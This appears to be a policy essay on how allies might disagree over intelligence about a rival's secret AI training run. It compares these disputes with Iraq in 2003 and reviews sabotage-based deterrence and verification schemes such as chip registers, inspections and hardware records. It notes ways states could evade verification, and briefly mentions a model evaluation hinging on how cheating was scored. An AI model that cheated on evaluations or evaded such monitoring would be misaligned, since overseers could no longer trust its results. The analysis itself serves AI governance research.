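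In 2003 the French discounted American claims mainly because they concluded in January that Bush had already decided on war. Allies could discount American AI estimates in the same way if they suspected a commercial motive. But commercial interests would not always favor a warning, because American chip companies lose sales when Washington restricts exports. A warning would be easier to believe if it led the government to give up valuable sales.

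### Why a split might be less likely

Any government can test an open-weight model for itself, which no government outside Iraq could do with the weapons Powell described. Holmes, the British ambassador in Paris, thought France might join the war if inspectors found something convincing, so evidence that every ally can check might matter to a government in France's position. Such evidence would have mattered much less to Germany, which had ruled out fighting even with UN approval. Tests of published models also would not settle a dispute about a secret one.

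Commercial satellites can photograph large data centres, so allies would not have to rely on an American official's description of a site. Independent photographs would have helped in 2003, when the Security Council could not check what Powell said about the bunkers at Taji. But photographs of a data centre would show only whether the building existed, not whether it was training a model, just as pictures of the Russian army near Ukraine did not show why it was there.

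A coalition could do many things short of war, which is the best reason to expect unity. In 2002 France voted with the United States for inspections, and Germany later backed the same goal of disarmament. Both refused when the proposal became an invasion. Allies also agreed to declare Russia in breach of the missile treaty, and Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran although they took no part in bombing it. On this evidence, allies with quite different estimates of a training run could agree to demand an explanation or restrict sales.

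Restrictions on chips are expensive for some countries, however. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands is therefore highly pivotal to any ban on selling these machines, with a π close to 1. This gives it more reason to join if it believes the warning, but it would also bear an unusually large share of the cost. If it doubted the evidence, its refusal could defeat the ban, whereas no single ally could have stopped the 2003 invasion by withholding its support.

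The arguments for unity are strongest for mild measures, and the arguments for division are mostly about belief and trust. Disputed estimates would therefore probably do the most damage when the proposed action falls between a mild measure and an attack. Allies can accept a mild measure at an estimate of 8 percent, and most would refuse to attack a nuclear-armed rival even at 80 percent. The threshold for costly export bans or sabotage is more likely to fall between two allies' honest estimates. Disputes over evidence could therefore cause more splits over AI than they did over Iraq, where Germany would have refused to take part whatever the evidence and France might well have done the same.

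### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is also central to the best-known proposal for controlling a rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state which tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power, and use missiles only as a last resort. Since every major power would know this, none would dare to try.

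The proposal concerns rivals, not allies, but it limits what an ally can achieve by disagreeing. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect an attack if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Whether an attack happens then depends on the most alarmed government. Suppose five governments each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for an intolerable one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one government is wrong is 41 percent. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor after Washington refused to bomb it, which shows that one government can also act on its own judgment within an alliance.

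A doubtful ally may also want to stop its partner from acting. Suppose the rival would retaliate against the whole coalition and do 15 units of harm to each member. With the earlier numbers, Eastland expects sabotage to prevent a loss of 0.08 × 0.8 × 100, or 6.4, so it expects to be worse off if anyone carries it out. Westland expects sabotage to prevent a loss of 22, which is more than the harm from retaliation. Eastland therefore has a reason to obstruct the sabotage or warn against it in public, even though the two allies disagree only about how many chips the rival is using.

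Deterrence therefore depends heavily on reliable knowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that states need clear red lines that others can monitor. It adds that security at AI laboratories must be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress. Few laboratories would aim for that combination. The ten states that signed the San Francisco Declaration want to stop the theft of AI technology, and if they succeed, China will find it harder to see what American companies are doing.

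Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about spying. They suggest that a previously unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. That may be true of companies whose staff use ordinary phones, but a secret government project would probably be more careful. Intercepted messages can also be as ambiguous as Powell's recordings were, and as hard to share without losing the source.

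The saboteur may not know whether the attack worked. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which helps an attacker avoid detection. A disappointing model might result from sabotage or bad luck. If the rival released nothing, allies could disagree about whether the danger had passed and whether to attack again.

Critics doubt that governments could keep AI deterrence stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, compare it with nuclear security, where a central danger is that someone "doesn't get the word" and acts on wrong or outdated information. They accept that deterrence could allow more time for safety research, but expect it to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will keep reducing the resources a dangerous project needs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence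 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Their paper is mainly about the United States and China, but two allies watching either country would face the same problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the difficulty and want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone" and do not attack data centres that only serve customers. Iraq offers some support for this, since the threat of war helped to get inspectors back in and may explain why Iraq began to co-operate. It is less encouraging about keeping allies together, because the coalition split while the inspectors were still working, even though their evidence was better than any intelligence service's.

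### Dismissing a true warning

The Iraq war made governments wary of false alarms, but a coalition can also fail by ignoring a true one. American analysts missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In early 2022 French and German officials doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, though they could partly make up for that mistake with sanctions and weapons once the invasion began. A coalition that dismissed a true warning about an AI training run might not get that chance, because the developer could copy the finished model and hide it.

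How much this matters depends on the loss, L. With a loss of 100, a cost of 30 and an 80 percent chance of success, a state acting alone wastes 30 if it responds to a false alarm and loses a net benefit of 50 if it ignores a true one. The threshold for attacking alone is then 37.5 percent, as calculated earlier, so neither Eastland nor Westland should act alone. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 3.75 percent and both should.

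Scher and colleagues would choose something like the larger figure, since they think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. But a government that attacks whenever it sees an 8 percent chance of a breach will attack eleven or twelve rivals that kept to the limit for every one that broke it. The calculation also leaves out the wars that those attacks might start. Many people who accept the arithmetic will reject the figure for L, and photographs of data centres cannot resolve that disagreement.

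In a letter that Burnham quoted to the parliamentary committee, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute described itself as "highly uncertain" about this. The warning concerns AI development in general, not one country's secret run, but it tests whether governments will act on an openly uncertain judgement. The British assessment of the 2013 gas attack in Syria was also fairly open about its gaps, and Parliament voted against the government even though the assessment was right about who was responsible.

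An honest intelligence service may also lose its allies' trust by issuing justified warnings. Suppose it warns them whenever it puts the chance of a breach at about 28 percent, because the possible loss is large enough to warrant a response. Even if its estimates are sound, nearly three in four of these warnings will be false alarms. Allies who remember only the false alarms may conclude that the service exaggerates and give its next report too little weight.

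## Ways to settle disputes over evidence among allies

An intelligence service can help allies judge its honesty by stating its warnings as probabilities, which they can check against what happens. Suppose it gives a 28 percent chance of a breach in each of five separate warnings, and all five prove false. An honest service would have such a run 19 percent of the time (0.72⁵), so its allies should not yet conclude that it exaggerates. After ten false alarms the figure is under 4 percent, and they would have good reason to doubt it. Allies who had been told only that the rival "may be in breach" could not do this calculation.

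### Stated probabilities and dissents

The inquiries into the Iraq error called on intelligence services to be more open about doubt. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence (2004) recommended that the Joint Intelligence Committee state any serious limitations of its intelligence beside its main judgements, but did not prescribe how to express uncertainty or minority views. The American commission's March 2005 report urged the agencies to encourage independent analysis and competing hypotheses.

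Both countries later attached percentages to standard words, but the two scales differ. American standards issued in 2015 use "unlikely" for a chance of 20 to 45 percent. The British scale uses "unlikely" for 25 to 35 percent and "realistic possibility" for 40 to just under 50. An event with a 42 percent chance is therefore "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. An ally whose threshold for joining is 25 percent cannot tell from the American "unlikely" whether the estimate is above or below it.

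Openness mainly helps with splits over trust. A partner that reports its own agencies' dissents shows that it shares more than what suits it, so its other reports deserve more weight. But a government can remove doubts before it publishes, as the United States did with the CIA's paper of October 2002. Readers can also misunderstand the doubts that are published, as they did with the "low confidence" rating for Syria's weapons programme. Even a candid government may not win support, as the British government found over Syria in 2013.

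### Independent collection and joint assessment

An ally with its own evidence does not have to trust its partner. The Dutch government said it could confirm the Russian missile violation independently. Few smaller allies can collect much beyond commercial satellite images, so they would still need a stronger partner to find out what a data centre's chips were doing.

Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on the self-interest of stronger ones. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third country might trust the Americans to catch Chinese violations because they would want to. This is a good reason to expect them to look hard, but it does not protect against false alarms, since the American government also badly wanted to find Iraq's weapons.

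In a joint assessment, analysts from several allies work from the original interviews, images and intercepts, so they could see whether three reports came from one informant. If they were assessing a training run, they could each write down the number of chips, the utilisation, the length of the run and the stages they were counting. Eastland and Westland, the two allies in the earlier example, would quickly discover that they disagreed only about whether a second site was part of the run. Each team should write down its estimate before the meeting. Otherwise the most senior or most confident team may persuade the rest, and their agreement will add little evidence.

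Co-operation among allies in assessing intelligence has a mixed record. NATO's members agreed about the Russian missile, but the services that discussed Curveball's reports in 2001 jointly endorsed his main claims, which proved false. A joint assessment can also reveal differences in assumptions, like those that divided Canadian and American analysts over Iraq, but the analysts may still keep their assumptions.

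Secrecy is the main practical obstacle to settling these disputes. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the originator's permission. One reluctant service can therefore prevent its evidence from being shared with the whole group.

### Early release

A government that releases intelligence early, as Washington did before the invasion of Ukraine, gives its allies time to check it before they have to decide. It also makes a prediction that events can prove wrong. For AI, allies could begin comparing photographs and chip orders while a data centre is under construction, well before the training run. A very large data centre may take two years to build, and the run may take only 100 days.

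Releasing intelligence early helps when allies are undecided and short of time. It may also expose a source, and a government will find it embarrassing to withdraw a claim it has published. Early release is unlikely to persuade allies who have already made up their minds, as Schröder had by September 2002.

### A neutral inspectorate

Allies could also agree in advance to accept the findings of inspectors who work for none of them, which would directly address a split over trust. The inspectors in Iraq were right about the aluminium tubes and the uranium papers, but the United States had never promised to accept their findings.

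Baker and colleagues think a state is more likely to trust a third party than a rival to inspect it in good faith. But a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major power. Even the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

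Inspectors are most persuasive when they can measure something. Under the INF Treaty, they had to distinguish the prohibited SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so they measured the neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements like this, which trained experts can validate independently. Inspectors can count chips as objectively as they counted missiles, but the paper argues that no comparable measurement can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

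### Chip registers and inspections

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the most detailed scheme for AI, a draft agreement. It would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the proposed limit on training.

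Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would give a technical body a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Iraq's unsupervised destruction of its weapons in 1991 shows why this rule is useful.

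A register would make some disputes much easier to settle, because an undeclared cluster would be a breach whatever it was computing.

However, the register does not reveal the clusters a government leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more in them about monitoring declared chips than about finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

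The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections of suspect sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The searches might stop someone from taking a model out on a portable drive, but 24 hours is long enough to delete records or send the model elsewhere over a network. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Inspecting a training run divided among 20 small sites, like the one described earlier, would use up the country's allowance for the year, even if the allies already knew where to look.

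Inspections need little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which an auditor directs a live video tour of a data centre to confirm that exported chips are there. The paper also suggests using export controls to test methods that a wider agreement might need later.

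### Records of what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips have computed. The owner could declare each piece of work while a secure device recorded a "fingerprint" of the data, a short number that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen pieces on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. If 1 percent of the declared pieces were false, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

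Baker and colleagues describe several ways to make such records. The chips could log their own activity, or separate devices could copy the data passing between chips. Power meters could also show whether the declared work accounts for all the work the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, but leaves it to others to decide which work is allowed.

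The lower the limit, the more complete the records must be. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Inspectors would have to account for only about a tenth of that work to rule out a secret run of 10²⁷ operations, but more than 99.9 percent of it to rule out a run of 10²⁴.

Allies must also trust the recording device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor. Both processors would check the same work, and the device would lock if their results differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the device if it believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie also want testers to examine a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand would give a 63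 percent chance of catching at least one of them. Testers would probably miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to steal a model.

None of this hardware is ready for a dispute between major powers. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research, though engineers might design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on securing chips for remote monitoring, and thought the most relevant estimate was two to five more years. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade both the chips' own records and the external devices until researchers solve several open problems.

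National intelligence would remain important. The technical body in the MIRI draft would have no spy agency and would rely mainly on what members told it. It would have to give everything it received to the United States and China, but the draft does not require it to share everything with other members. Baker and colleagues list intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews among the methods that states could use soonest, but warn that third parties find intelligence harder to verify. At least at first, smaller allies would still depend heavily on evidence they had to take on trust, like the evidence Powell presented to the Security Council.

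### Joint testing of models

Government institutes can settle some disputes over a model's capabilities by testing it together, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. They should agree on the scoring rules first, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. If allies chose a rule after seeing the results, each could pick the one that suited its policy.

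If the developer has not published the model, the testers also need to know that they have been given the right one. Scher and Thiergart describe running it in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. The testers could then confirm that the code and weights matched those the developer was using. But existing chips may not be secure against a determined state, and the science of testing is at an early stage. Joint testing also requires the owner's co-operation, so it would not settle a dispute about a model the rival denied having.

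### Agreeing on what counts as enough evidence

Allies can gather better evidence and still disagree about whether it is good enough. The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections based on "credible information". It also allows "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to military strikes, based on "credible evidence". It defines neither term. Resolution 1441 similarly did not specify how serious an Iraqi failure had to be.

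Before they accuse anyone, allies could agree on a standard of evidence for each action. They can use the likelihood ratio to do this even if they start from different estimates. Eastland puts the chance of a breach at 8 percent and Westland at 28 percent. The table shows how strong new evidence would have to be for each to reach the joining thresholds calculated earlier.

| Proposed action | Joining threshold | Ratio Eastland needs | Ratio Westland needs |
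|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sanctions that need every ally | 5% | Already above | Already above |
| Chip sanctions that work almost as well without the ally | 20% | 2.9 | Already above |
| Sabotage by hackers | 25% | 3.8 | Already above |
| Air strike on the data centre | 75% | 34.5 | 7.7 |

If the two allies set the standard for an air strike at 35, any evidence that met it would persuade both. The more doubtful ally in effect sets the standard, so acting together might require Westland to wait even after it was convinced.

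Nobody can calculate exactly how much a piece of evidence should count, but allies could sort kinds of evidence in advance. A photograph of cooling equipment would count for little, because every large data centre has it, while an undeclared cluster with records of a prohibited run would count for a great deal. Allies should also list what would count in the rival's favour. With such a list, American analysts might have had to say what explanation of the aluminium tubes they would have accepted.

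The agreement should also cover obstruction. Baker and colleagues note that it could treat a refusal to co-operate with verification as a procedural violation. Allies could then respond to the refusal without inferring, as Australia's ONA did, that the rival must be hiding something. This might have mattered in 2003, when the British ambassador in Paris thought open Iraqi obstruction could bring France into the war.

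Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could require the rival to switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This would pause a suspected run on those clusters while allies examined the evidence, but it could be very expensive and would not stop a run on hidden chips.

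In early 2003, Canada proposed a list of disarmament tasks for Iraq and a deadline for completing them, which came close to an agreed standard. The plan failed because Chirac rejected any ultimatum and the Americans would not wait, and clearer wording would not have changed that.

### What better evidence cannot settle

These remedies can narrow a split over belief or trust, but they do not resolve disagreements about how dangerous the rival is or what to do about it. Even if inspectors proved that a training run had exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, an ally that considered the resulting model harmless would see no reason to attack. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the danger it was written for.

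The MIRI draft is meant to settle the question of danger in advance. Governments that joined would declare that superintelligent AI anywhere threatens them all, and would presume that any unauthorised development above the draft's limits was aimed at building it. A government that had signed under pressure from Washington or Beijing might still not believe the presumption when someone proposed a strike. The draft also requires any strike to be "necessary and proportionate". Two governments could accept the same inspectors' report and disagree about whether bombing a data centre met that test.
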